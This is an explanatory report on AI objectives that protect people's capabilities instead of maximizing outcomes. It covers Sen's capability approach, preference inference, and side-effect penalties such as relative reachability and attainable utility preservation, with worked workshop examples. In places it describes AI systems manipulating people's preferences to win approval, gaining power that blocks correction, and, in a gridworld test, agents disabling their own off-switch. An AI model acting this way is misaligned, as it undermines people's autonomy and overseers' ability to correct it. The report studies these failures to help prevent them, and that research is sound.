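# Protecting What Other Agents Can Do as an Aim for AI, Instead of Maximizing Outcomes

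## What a capability is, and how an AI can change one

A capability-protecting objective is an AI system's goal of protecting what people, or other agents, are able to do and be. The system chooses actions based on which options they open or close for others, including options that nobody is about to take up. With most other AI objectives, a designer picks an outcome, such as a finished task or a high score in a game, and trains or programs the system to produce as much of it as possible.

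The proposal draws on two bodies of work that developed separately. The capability approach is a framework for judging how well people's lives are going and how good their social arrangements are. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began it in the 1970s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and many others have extended it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns, largely by trial and error, which actions earn it the most reward. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses reinforcement learning to design an agent that does its task while preserving its own ability to pursue other goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) combines the two bodies of work, drawing on Sen to define an objective under which a robot steers toward situations where the people around it can attain many different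 goals.

In this report, "capability" always means something an agent has a real opportunity to do or be. AI researchers often use the word for how skilled a system is, for instance at writing code, but this report calls that "skill" or "ability".

### Functionings, capabilities and capability sets

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, being educated or travelling. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. In his lecture *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) distinguishes the two by comparing a person who is fasting with one who is starving for lack of food. Both go without food, so they share a functioning, and a survey that recorded only what people ate would not distinguish them. But only the person fasting has the opportunity to eat. Sen wrote in a later essay on economic development that a person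 with no option but to starve cannot be said to fast.

The opportunity has to be real, so the absence of a prohibition is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen who has the legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no way to get there. She has the formal freedom to vote but lacks the capability. A woman who lives next door to a polling station also lacks the capability if her country doesn't allow women to vote.

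A person's capability set is the collection of all the combinations of functionings she could achieve. Sen's formal version treats each combination as a list with one entry per functioning, and the capability set as all the lists from which the person can choose. The combinations matter because choosing one option can rule out another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor single parent in a society with few social services. She can take a job with long hours and a long commute, which would feed the family, or stay at home and look after her children properly, but she cannot do both. Assessing each opportunity separately would wrongly suggest that she could.

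Economists already had a concept similar to the capability set, the budget set, which contains every bundle of goods a consumer can afford. In standard theory, however, only the best bundle counts, so a consumer who lost all the others would buy the same things and be just as well off. Sen thought this confused how much freedom someone has with how much that freedom matters. People can disagree about how much it matters, but a person who has lost every option but one has certainly lost freedom, even if she would have chosen that one anyway.

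Sen offered two ways to account for the loss. An evaluator can value the set of options as well as the option chosen from it, or she can describe the chosen option more fully as "choosing x from the set S", which he wrote as x/S and called a refined functioning. Fasting is a refined functioning because it means going hungry when food is available. If S shrinks to a smaller set T, the person may still do x, but x/S has become x/T. The second way blurs the line between outcomes and options, since an AI that maximized refined functionings would also be tracking options.

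Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of a capability should include only valuable doings and beings. This report uses a neutral definition, so the ability to pollute a river is a capability, just as the ability to read is. Which capabilities deserve protection is a separate question, and Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities is one well-known answer.

### Conversion factors

Owning a thing does not guarantee being able to use it. In Sen's example, two people own identical bicycles, but one of them is disabled, so their abilities to get about are very different. A conversion factor is a condition that determines how far a resource becomes a capability, and writers in the field usually sort these factors into three groups. Personal factors include the rider's physical condition and whether she has been taught to cycle. Social factors include laws, hierarchies and customs,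 such as a custom against women riding bicycles. Environmental factors include climate, terrain and roads. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, compare owning a bicycle in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, to owning one in a desert.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, restated Sen's model for readers in AI. A person has certain resources and characteristics and lives under certain social conditions. She chooses how to use the resources, and the result is a list of functionings. Her freedom is the set of all lists she could reach by choosing different resources or using them differently. In their notation, the personal characteristics and social conditions stay constant, and an AI system is one more resource, like a library book or a two-storey house.

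That picture suits a product someone buys, but an AI that acts in the world can also change the constants. It can supply a resource or take one away. It can change a personal conversion factor by teaching someone a skill, or by doing a job for her so consistently that she forgets how. It can also change a rule about who may use what, which adds or removes capabilities without changing any resource or person. Ratti and Graves, drawing on the philosopher of technology Ilse Oosterlaken, add that some changes happen more slowly. Telemedicine changed the relationship between patients and doctors as well as the cost of seeing a doctor, and social media have changed what people consider a friendship, so the capability itself is no longer quite the same.

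Turner and colleagues give the example of a robotic factory assistant that has a badly specified goal and breaks an expensive piece of equipment. The designers notice and correct the goal at once, but the equipment, which could make several kinds of product, stays broken. If nobody wanted most of those products that afternoon, the day's output could look normal even though the factory had lost many options.

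### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

To build any of this into an AI, a designer needs a description of the world in which "could achieve" has a definite value, and reinforcement learning provides one. A state is the condition of the world at a given moment, in as much detail as the problem requires. In each state an agent chooses an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state. A reward function formally represents a goal by assigning a number to each action in each state. For example, the goal of reaching the town might be represented by a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise.

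Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor, γ (gamma), which is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.996, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, a reward of 1 that is twenty steps away is worth about 0.92 now. With γ at 0.9, it would be worth about 0.12.

The attainable utility of a goal is the expected score an agent could get for that goal if it pursued the goal from now on, as well as possible. When the agent's first action is already fixed, the definition comes to this:

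$$Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q_R(s',a')\right]$$

Here R is the reward function for the goal, s is the present state, and a is the action the agent takes in it. The attainable utility Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the agent could get from the next state, s′, if it then took the best available action, a′. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Since Q appears on both sides of the equation, the same rule applies at the next state and at each state after it.

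Attainable utility closely resembles a capability. Both concern what would happen if the agent tried, whether or not it ever does. An agent can have a high attainable utility for reaching the town and spend its whole life at home. Attainable utility also reflects conversion factors. Suppose two people each have a bicycle and can attempt the action "ride to town". The practised cyclist would reach the town, but someone who never learned to ride would probably fall off, so their attainable utilities differ even though they have the same bicycle. A missing road or a hostile policeman would also change attainable utility by changing what happens when someone tries to ride to town.

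But each attainable utility covers only one goal, so approximating a capability set requires many goals, and someone has to choose them. The formula also assumes that the agent acts optimally. Suppose a gate between a woman and the town has a combination lock, and she does not know the combination. Entering the right digits is among the actions open to her, so her attainable utility is high, yet in any ordinary sense she is locked in. Heitzig and Potham avoid this assumption by giving the robot a model of how people behave when pursuing a given goal, with their limited knowledge and their expectations of one another. They also point out that earlier proposals, including that of Turner and colleagues, measure what the AI agent itself can still achieve, which may differ from what the people near it can achieve.

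### A shared workshop

A small example lets us compare the proposals on the same facts. A workshop has four machines: a bench, a kiln, a saw and a press. Two people, Ana and Ben, work there, and each can use the bench and the kiln. A robot looks after the workshop and can take an action called "reassign", which gives Ana access to all four machines and leaves Ben with only the bench. The robot can operate all four whether or not it takes this action. Today Ana wants to use the saw, and Ben wants to use the bench.

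| | Can use now | Can use after "reassign" | Wants today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | bench, kiln | bench, kiln, saw, press | saw |
| Ben | bench, kiln | bench | bench |
| Robot | all four | all four | – |

Using a given machine counts as one goal. A person who goes to a machine is certain to get to use it if they have access and never does otherwise, so every probability is 0 or 1. There is no discounting, so how long a person takes doesn't matter.

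If the robot does nothing, Ben gets the bench but Ana does not get the saw. If it reassigns, both get what they want today, so a robot whose objective was to satisfy as many of today's wishes as possible would reassign. Ben's functioning would be the same in either case, since he spends the day at the bench. But reassigning would shrink his capability set, because he would lose the option of using the kiln, even though he had no plans to use it. The kiln and Ben's skill at firing pots would stay the same. Only the rule about access would change, which in Sen's terms is a social conversion factor.

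Whether the robot should reassign depends on choices that anyone writing a capability-protecting objective has to make. The writer must first decide whose abilities to protect, since the change expands Ana's, reduces Ben's and leaves the robot's own as they were. The writer must also decide how to measure ability. In the workshop a 0 or a 1 is enough, but real opportunities involve probability and delay, and they depend on how people behave. The writer then has to combine the measurements, first within one person, so that Ana's access to four machines becomes a single score, and then between people, so that her two new machines can be weighed against Ben's lost one. (Heitzig and Potham build their objective in this order, from one goal to one person to several people, and then extend it over time.) All the scores depend on a list of goals, which people could dispute. For example, someone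 who regarded the saw and the press as two routes to the same goal would credit Ana with a smaller gain. Finally, the writer must decide how the robot should use the result. It might pick the action with the highest score, or it might pursue some other task and accept a penalty for the capabilities it changes in the process.

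## Reasons for and against protecting capabilities instead of promoting outcomes

A workshop robot that maximizes outcomes, in this case the number of wishes it satisfies today, will reassign the machines and leave Ben without the kiln. It isn't obvious that he has lost anything, because if he never wants the kiln, no moment in his life will go worse without it.

Defenders of capabilities think he has lost something, or at least that an AI should act as though he had. Their four main arguments rest on quite different premises.

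### Wants that adapt to deprivation

When people can get less, they often come to want less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes adaptive preferences as those that people unconsciously fit to oppressive social conditions. Someone who has come to want less is easy to satisfy, so we cannot tell from satisfied wants whether a person is doing well or has stopped hoping. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, this is a common reason for rejecting happiness as the measure of wellbeing. Suppose the robot takes away Ben's access to the kiln, and a year later he has stopped thinking about pottery. A robot that measures what Ben could do if he tried will still register the loss, but one that counts satisfied wants will not.

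The best-known evidence that people's wants adapt to deprivation comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Among widowers, 45.6% rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were an especially deprived group in health and nutrition. Sen reported these figures and Nussbaum repeated them. Course notes from Pomona College record a student's objection that the widows may have had other priorities, and so may not have been mistaken about what they needed. The survey also asked people to judge their health, not what they wanted, and a widow who thought herself well might still have wanted more food. The figures show that self-reports can miss deprivation, but they are only indirect evidence that wants adapt.

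Putting up with bad treatment does not prove that a person's wants are defective. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, contrasts theories on which such a woman is irrational or lacks autonomy with theories on which accepting the abuse can be a sound response to her alternatives. The case for capabilities still largely holds despite this dispute, because an evaluator can see that her alternatives are bad without deciding whether her judgement is faulty.

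But protecting capabilities does not correct adapted wants. The Pomona notes point out that Sen and Nussbaum leave adults free to decide whether to use a capability, and people with malformed preferences will base that decision on those preferences. If Ben has come to believe that pottery is not for people like him, keeping the kiln open to him won't get him to use it. The notes suggest education as the remedy, which is easier to defend for children than for adults.

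### Inferring wants from behaviour

An outcome maximizer might aim instead at what people really want beneath their adapted preferences, but it would have to find out what that is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing people's behaviour is not enough to do this. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. Her policy is π = p(R). An observer sees only π, and any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces exactly that policy.

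Ben goes to the bench every day. He may want the bench and choose sensibly, he may want nothing in particular and go there out of habit, or he may detest the bench and reliably pick whatever he likes least. He would behave the same way in all three cases, so the robot can't learn which is true by watching him for longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, doesn't help here. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The "habit" explanation is among the simplest. The explanation that Ben wants the opposite of what he seems to want is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only puts a minus sign in front of both R and p. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could rig a language to make any chosen explanation short.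 Choosing the wrong explanation can matter a lot, because whatever the AI does, it falls short on some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Some ambiguity remains even if the AI knows how people turn wants into choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers people who choose better actions more often, according to a known rule:

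$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

Here π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and Q is the action's value to the person, including what it leads to later. If Ben chooses the bench about 2.7 times as often as the kiln, the bench is worth one unit more to him, but the two values could be 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. Different reward functions can produce the same differences in value, and they may lead to different predictions about what he would want once the robot has changed the rules of the workshop.

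People's wants also change while the AI is learning them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that people revise their preferences through learning and reflection, and sometimes on purpose, as when someone practises an art to appreciate it better. Heitzig and Potham cite both problems as reasons for a robot to protect people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals, and not to estimate their actual goals at all.

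Uncertainty about what people want is a reason for an AI to be cautious, but it can be cautious and still aim to give people what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when others are being irrational, so they must share some assumptions about what people want, which designers could build into an AI. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes keeping every reward function that fits the evidence and acting robustly across the whole set. Other researchers study assistance games, in which an assistant and a human share a reward function that only the human knows. The assistant in *AssistanceZero* (2025) faces about 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences change from round to round, but also proves limits on what an assistant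 can learn in some of these settings.

A capability measure doesn't fully avoid the problem either. Heitzig and Potham's robot doesn't need to know which goal Ben actually has, but it needs a model of human behaviour. That model is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and behaviour alone determines neither the planner nor the reward. The robot could ask Ben to try for the kiln and watch him, but it would have to assume that he was really trying.

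### The value of choosing for oneself

Even if the robot could read Ben's wants perfectly, one could still object to the reassignment because deciding for oneself is arguably part of a good life, and a record of what each person ended up with leaves that out. London and Heidari compare someone who is free to take time off but works long hours because the job is fulfilling with someone who has no real freedom to relax. Both may work the same hours, but only the second person lives below an acceptable social minimum. They base this judgment on an interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a plan of one's own, which they think people share however much they disagree about the good life.

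Many extra options are not benefits, though, so choice is not valuable as such. London and Heidari accept this. A voice-controlled speaker expands what its owner can do by letting her play music without reaching for a phone, but for many owners it does nothing for the life they want to lead. London and Heidari call this a weak benefit, and they call a benefit meaningful if it improves a person's basic capabilities or the best lives open to her, as judged by her own considered values. If losses work the same way, losing the kiln matters to Ben when pottery has a place in a life he has reason to want.

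Those who favor promoting outcomes can try to answer the argument by counting free choice as part of the outcome, as Sen's refined functionings do, but they then concede much of the case for protecting capabilities.

### When serving intentions changes them

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, see a danger in AI that does exactly what people intend. They assume that people's intentions respond to outside influences, which will include the AI's own recommendations. An AI that optimizes for approval can get it more easily when people want simple, predictable things. People may not notice that their wants are changing, because they can still feel in control after they have lost it. The paper concludes that such an AI will tend to narrow what people want even if it is truthful and seeks no power for itself.

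They illustrated the argument with simulations of a person choosing repeatedly among four options. In the first simulation, the options paid 1, 4, 10 and 100 with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so each was worth 1 on average. The simulated person chose at random, and an AI estimated the values by watching. The AI formed preferences even though the options were equally good. Across ten runs of 10,000 choices, it rated the first option best 23% of the time, the second 28%, the third 31% and the fourth 18%.

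The next simulation let the person's valuations drift at random, and all four options stayed in use. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that recommended the option it estimated the person valued most and raised the person's valuation of that option by 1/200 of the size of the random influences. Over 10,000 steps, one option displaced the others, and the person's total reward rose.

A small, steady nudge can eventually outweigh much larger random pushes because the random pushes largely cancel out while the nudge accumulates. For example, 10,000 steps of size 1 in random directions typically move a quantity about 100 units from where it began, while 10,000 steps of 0.005 in the same direction move it 50. When the AI knew only the person's initial valuations and never updated them, the narrowing was less severe but still occurred. A hard limit on how far the AI could lower the value of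 an option largely preserved the range of choices, a result that Mitelut and colleagues call trivial.

The simulation assumes that recommendations raise the value of what they recommend, so it shows what follows from such an influence but provides no evidence about how strongly real assistants influence people. It also fits protecting capabilities less well than it first appears to, because the simulated person could have taken any of the three neglected options at any time. A measure of what she could achieve if she tried would therefore show no loss, even though she gradually became less inclined to try. Anyone persuaded by this argument has to protect the way people form their wants as well as their opportunities.

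Mitelut and colleagues' own definition of agency does cover both. They score each available goal by its contribution to long-term wellbeing and the person's capacity to reach it, and then score an action a by the sum

$$K'(F_t,a)=\sum_i U_i(a)\,f(g_{i,t+1})$$

where f is the value of goal g after the action. The weight U is 1 if the goal has kept or gained value, and some other number, ζ, if it has lost value. They extend the sum to everyone affected, add it to the AI's ordinary objective, and suggest that a suitable ζ could prevent any economic gain from outweighing a loss of agency. But the formula has a flaw. A goal that disappears completely has f = 0, and ζ times 0 is 0 whatever ζ is. If each accessible machine in the workshop is worth 1, doing nothing scores 4 and reassigning scores 5, and no choice of ζ can protect Ben's kiln. Subtracting a penalty in proportion to the value lost would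 fix this.

Mitelut and colleagues argue that unless designers separately specify the aim of keeping people in control of their lives, an AI will represent it poorly. This is their reply to the objection that people who ask an AI for help already have this aim implicitly, so an AI that really served their intentions would not reduce their control. Later work supports their worry about an AI serving wants that it can itself change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight natural definitions of alignment for such cases and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or make the AI impractically cautious. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if the only test is whether people's expressed preferences are satisfied, an AI that respects their agency can look the same as one that gains compliance by shaping what they want.

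### Options as a means to outcomes

The best reply in defense of promoting outcomes is that a good maximizer would protect options anyway. If the robot doesn't know what Ben will want next week, it has reason to keep the kiln available to him even if unused options have no value in themselves. Economists including David Kreps and Kenneth Arrow have modelled this preference for flexibility.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, proved a version of the point for AI. In their model an assistant starts out with only a probability distribution over its designer's possible goals, and the designer reveals the true goal later. They compare it to an empty restaurant, which should prepare for a range of orders before any customer has sat down. If the designer has a fixed chance p of revealing the goal at each step, the assistant does best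 before then by maximizing

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s)]$$

with an adjusted discount factor. The first average is the immediate reward across the possible goals R. The second is how well the assistant could do from state s once it knew the goal. An assistant that cares only about outcomes therefore puts some weight on staying able to serve many goals, and more weight the sooner it expects to learn the right one.

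The workshop gives similar results. Suppose reassigning is permanent and each person wants one machine a day. On each later day, Ben wants the kiln with probability q, and Ana wants the saw or the press with probability r. Reassigning satisfies one extra wish today. On each later day, it satisfies an average of r more wishes for Ana and q fewer for Ben. Over n later days, an outcome maximizer should therefore leave the machines alone if n(q − r) is greater than 1. If q is 0.3, r is 0.1 and n is 10, then n(q − r) is 2, so Ben keeps the kiln.

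This argument depends mostly on irreversibility. If the robot could restore the old arrangement on any morning, it would lose nothing by reassigning today and could decide again tomorrow. On the instrumental view, options need protection only when they would be hard to get back.

### Where the two views still part

Now suppose Ben dislikes pottery and certainly always will, so q is 0. The outcome maximizer will take away his access to the kiln for the smallest gain to Ana, while a capability-protecting robot still counts this as a loss. Intuitions about whether it should differ from case to case. A law that forbids people to leave their religion doesn't change the daily life of a believer who would never leave, yet many people would say it wrongs her. An outcome theorist can reply that in real life nobody is that certain, and that the law also harms other people. But few people would feel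 as strongly about the kiln, which suggests that unused options are not all equally valuable, as London and Heidari's account would predict.

The views also diverge as AI gets better at prediction. On the instrumental view, options are worth keeping because the AI doesn't know what people will want, so the better the robot can predict Ben's choices, the fewer options it has reason to keep for him. The robot might also make q smaller by changing Ben's preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites earlier work showing that recommender systems can gain an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

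Another difference is whose abilities count. In the 2022 model, the assistant preserves its own ability to serve the designer's goals, and the human only reveals those goals. If Ben wants a fired pot next week, the workshop robot can fire one for him whether or not it reassigns, so reassigning doesn't reduce its ability to serve his goals unless he wants to fire the pot himself. Turner and colleagues warn that increasing an AI's power can be a bad idea when people share its environment, because the added power may prevent them from correcting the AI.

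### Self-binding and paternalism

Some people want fewer options. London and Heidari describe someone who installs software before a night out to stop herself sending messages while drunk, and an older person who sets up an AI system to cut off scam calls. An AI that never reduced anyone's options could not help either of them. But the ability to restrict oneself is also a capability, and refusing to help would take it away. London and Heidari accept these restrictions because the person imposes them on herself to prevent behaviour she can foresee, and because they are limited in duration and extent. They also distinguish a person's considered values from her passing desires, and the software serves her considered values.

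A permanent restriction is harder to handle. If Ben asks the robot to bar him from the kiln for good, either answer removes an option, and a robot that measures his options far into the future may well refuse. By the same reasoning, it might discourage him from marrying or training for a long career, since either choice rules out many other lives. But people have options partly so that they can choose some and give up others. A sensible capability-protecting AI would need to treat options that people give up themselves differently from options it takes away.

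Critics also call the capability approach paternalistic. The Pomona notes distinguish two senses of the charge. The approach is paternalistic in the sense that it holds some things are good for people whether or not they want them, but it doesn't force anyone to use a capability. An AI could still be paternalistic in the second sense, for example if Ben knows all the facts and tells the robot to go ahead with the reassignment, but it refuses in order to protect him.

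London and Heidari have a test for such cases. In their example, a man absorbed in conversation steps onto a downtown train when he meant to go uptown, and his friend pulls him off. The friend is justified because he knows what the man would choose if he were thinking clearly, the man is missing a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and pulling him off harms him less than taking the wrong train would. The robot fails this test because Ben isn't missing any relevant fact, and if he were, the robot could tell him. London and Heidari expect justified paternalism to be rare, partly because outsiders tend to misjudge people's values.

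Judging that people's wants have merely adapted to their circumstances can itself be disrespectful. Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's account of adapted wants, which relies on an objective view of what is good for people, respects people in one way but not in another that an acceptable account needs. But rejecting capabilities does not avoid the problem. *Position* (2026) argues against aligning AI with aggregated human preferences because these frequently drive societies toward dysfunction, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls for AI that proactively supports human flourishing. Both proposals require somebody to judge what is good for people. People have more room to reject that judgement when an AI secures opportunities for them than when it tries to make them flourish.

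### Respecting capabilities and promoting them

An AI can respect capabilities by not damaging them, or promote them by trying to increase them as much as possible. A robot that did nothing all day could respect capabilities, but it would fail to promote them whenever it could have done something useful.

London and Heidari make room for both, with two conditions that every interaction must meet and a higher standard for assistance. First, an interaction must leave a person with at least one way of living in which she reaches a minimum level of every basic capability. They use Nussbaum's ten central capabilities as their list. Second, it must not worsen the best lives open to her by her own considered values. If Q is the set of lives she could lead before the interaction, Q′ is the set afterwards, and M(Q, v) contains the lives in Q that no other available life beats according to her values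 v, the second condition is

$$\forall b \in M(Q,v)\ \exists b' \in Q' : v(b') \succeq v(b)$$

For each of a person's best lives, at least one equally good life must remain. Her values can have several dimensions, such as work and family, and one life counts as better than another only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. Assistance is meaningful only if it improves either her basic capabilities or those best lives.

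These conditions allow an AI to remove options. The robot may take away Ben's access to the kiln if his best lives all revolve around carpentry. But if one of them is a potter's life and losing the kiln would leave him no equally good life, the robot may not take it away however much Ana gains, because the condition applies to each person separately. The robot would therefore have to know what Ben values. The conditions also hold his values fixed, so a robot could talk him out of pottery and then take away the kiln without breaching them. London and Heidari leave changing values to later work and say that their model is not currently meant for automated checks of AI systems.

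Heitzig and Potham favour promoting over protecting. Their robot "softly" maximizes a measure of human power, favouring higher-scoring actions without always choosing the highest. They object that London and Heidari's approach needs a deep understanding of meaning and a list of fundamental capabilities that is difficult to compile. Their own robot needs neither, but if it could give Ana either the saw or the press, and each would increase her score equally, it would have no reason to pick the saw, which she wants. They expect the robot to follow orders because doing so increases what people can attain, so Ana could presumably ask for the saw.

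An AI that promotes capabilities is still a maximizer, but of capabilities instead of satisfied wishes, and it can trade Ben's loss for Ana's gain if the scoring allows. The arguments about adapted wants and inference mainly concern what an AI should measure, so they apply to both respecting and promoting capabilities. The argument from the value of choosing fits respect more naturally, since someone who thinks Ben is entitled to decide about his own options will not accept that Ana's gain of two options justifies his loss. Designers can also combine the approaches by promoting capabilities subject to floors or constraints.

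### Standards that depend on the AI's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should meet standards that suit its social role and that its stakeholders negotiate and agree on. They would replace preferences as the target for AI with these standards, not with a capability score. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant is not overconfident about what a person wants, and when she faces options that are hard to compare, it helps her decide well but doesn't decide for her. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it refuses to harm other people for her.

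They think training already works partly this way. When companies train language models on human ratings, the raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. Those ratings measure how well an answer meets a standard, and may not match what the raters want for themselves.

In the workshop, a caretaker who looks after shared equipment would normally ask Ben before giving up his access, regardless of the count. If Ben agreed, the caretaker would have no reason to protect him from his own decision. The caretaker role handles consent better than a simple count of wishes or machines. It gives less guidance when Ben says no and Ana's need is urgent, or when the stakeholders cannot agree on what a good caretaker would do. In those cases, someone still has to compare what each person stands to gain and lose.

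## Penalties that preserve the AI's own ability to pursue other goals

To compare what Ana gains with what Ben loses, an AI needs to measure what each of them can do. The best-known early proposals for protecting options, published between 2018 and 2020, measured only what the AI itself could still bring about. Their immediate purpose was to stop robots from breaking things.

### The side-effect problem

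A designer can usually reward the task she wants done, but she can't list everything the robot shouldn't do along the way. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase. The designer could add penalties for broken vases, spilled paint and torn cables, and she would still have forgotten something. AI researchers call this unlisted damage side effects. An impact measure is a penalty that discourages side effects in general, based on how much the robot changes the world or its own ability to achieve things in it.

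A flat ban on irreversible changes would be too strict. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the vase with an omelette. A robot can cross a room without breaking a vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, and a ban would rule out the omelette however much somebody wanted it. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

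$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the new state is from a baseline state, s′, and β weights the penalty. With a suitable β, the reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, but the reward for arriving a second earlier doesn't justify breaking a vase. Designers disagree about the right baseline. The examples below use the state that would follow if the robot did nothing for one step.

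### Relative reachability

One simple choice for d is the difficulty of returning to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as 1 if the robot can certainly get there and 0 if it never can, with values in between if getting there is uncertain or if delay is penalized. The penalty for being in state s when the baseline is s′ is then 1 − R(s; s′). Any irreversible act incurs the full penalty, so a robot that has broken one vase is not penalized further for breaking a hundred.

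Relative reachability avoids this by considering every state, not just the baseline:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

For each state s in the set S of all states, the formula compares how easily the robot could reach s from the baseline with how easily it can reach s from where it is now. It counts any drop, ignores any gain, and averages the drops.

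Suppose a room holds three vases, and the robot can break them but not mend them. Ignoring the robot's position, the room has eight possible states, since each vase is either whole or broken. Breaking one vase makes four of the eight states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking all three raises it to 0.875, so each additional vase adds less than the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, the first would still add 0.5, and the other ninety-nine together would add slightly less than that. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, which would help, but someone would have to supply the weights.

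They tested the idea in gridworlds, simulated worlds in which a robot moves one square at a time. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, and a slightly longer path pushes it aside. After either push, the robot can't return the world exactly to its earlier state, because it ends up on the other side of the box. The simple penalty was therefore the same for both paths, so the robot took the shorter one. With relative reachability, it took the longer path, because a box stuck in a corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else.

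Two features of the experiment would be hard to reproduce outside a gridworld. Krakovna and colleagues tuned β separately for each world, using a measure of good behaviour that was hidden from the robot and that the designer of a real robot would not have. They also computed reachability between all pairs of states, which would mean a trillion pairs in a world with a million states.

### Attainable utility preservation

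Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a few auxiliary goals, which it never has to pursue, and penalizes it for changing how well it could pursue them:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

R is the reward for the task, n is the number of auxiliary goals, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the agent's attainable utility for auxiliary goal i after action a. λ has the same role as β. The absolute value penalizes gains in ability as much as losses, which is a disputed choice. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary goal for each state and a penalty for losses only.

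For a case with numbers, suppose the workshop robot has to fetch clay. The direct route earns it a reward of 1, but on the way it would knock over the kiln and wreck it. A detour earns 0.9 and damages nothing. The designer gives it four auxiliary goals, one for using each machine. If the robot does nothing it could use all four, so every attainable utility is 1. After the direct route, the one for the kiln is 0. The scores are

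$$\text{direct: } 1-\tfrac{\lambda}{4}(0+1+0+0)=1-\tfrac{\lambda}{4}\qquad\text{detour: } 0.9-\tfrac{\lambda}{4}(0+0+0+0)=0.9$$

The robot takes the detour if λ is greater than 0.4. At 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the direct route scores about 0.83. At 0.2 it scores 0.95, and the kiln is lost. (In those experiments they divided the sum by the agent's total attainable utility under inaction, not by n, so that the scale of the goals' rewards would not matter. Here both numbers are 4.)

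### Why random goals were enough

Picking the auxiliary goals by hand would again require designers to list the things they care about, so Turner and colleagues generated the goals at random. Each goal assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state of a gridworld, and carried no information about what the designers wanted. They tested the method on five levels, each with a different way for the agent to fail.

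| What the agent should not do | Ordinary learner | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a crate into a corner | fails | passes | passes |
| Bump into a person | fails | passes | passes |
| Disable its own off-switch | fails | fails | passes |
| Rescue a vase, then put it back in danger | passes | fails | passes |
| Block a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes |

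The comparison is limited evidence about which measure is better, because Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass every level if it used the same baseline as AUP and also penalized gains. The version of AUP in the table also had a perfect model of each level and looked several steps ahead, while a version that learned without such a model disabled the off-switch.

The default was thirty random goals, but surprisingly, five were enough on the crate level. Turner and colleagues concluded that attainable utilities for different goals are related. Otherwise, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "leave the crate where someone can move it". For example, someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, whatever she might have wanted to do there, and a destroyed robot can't pursue any goal.

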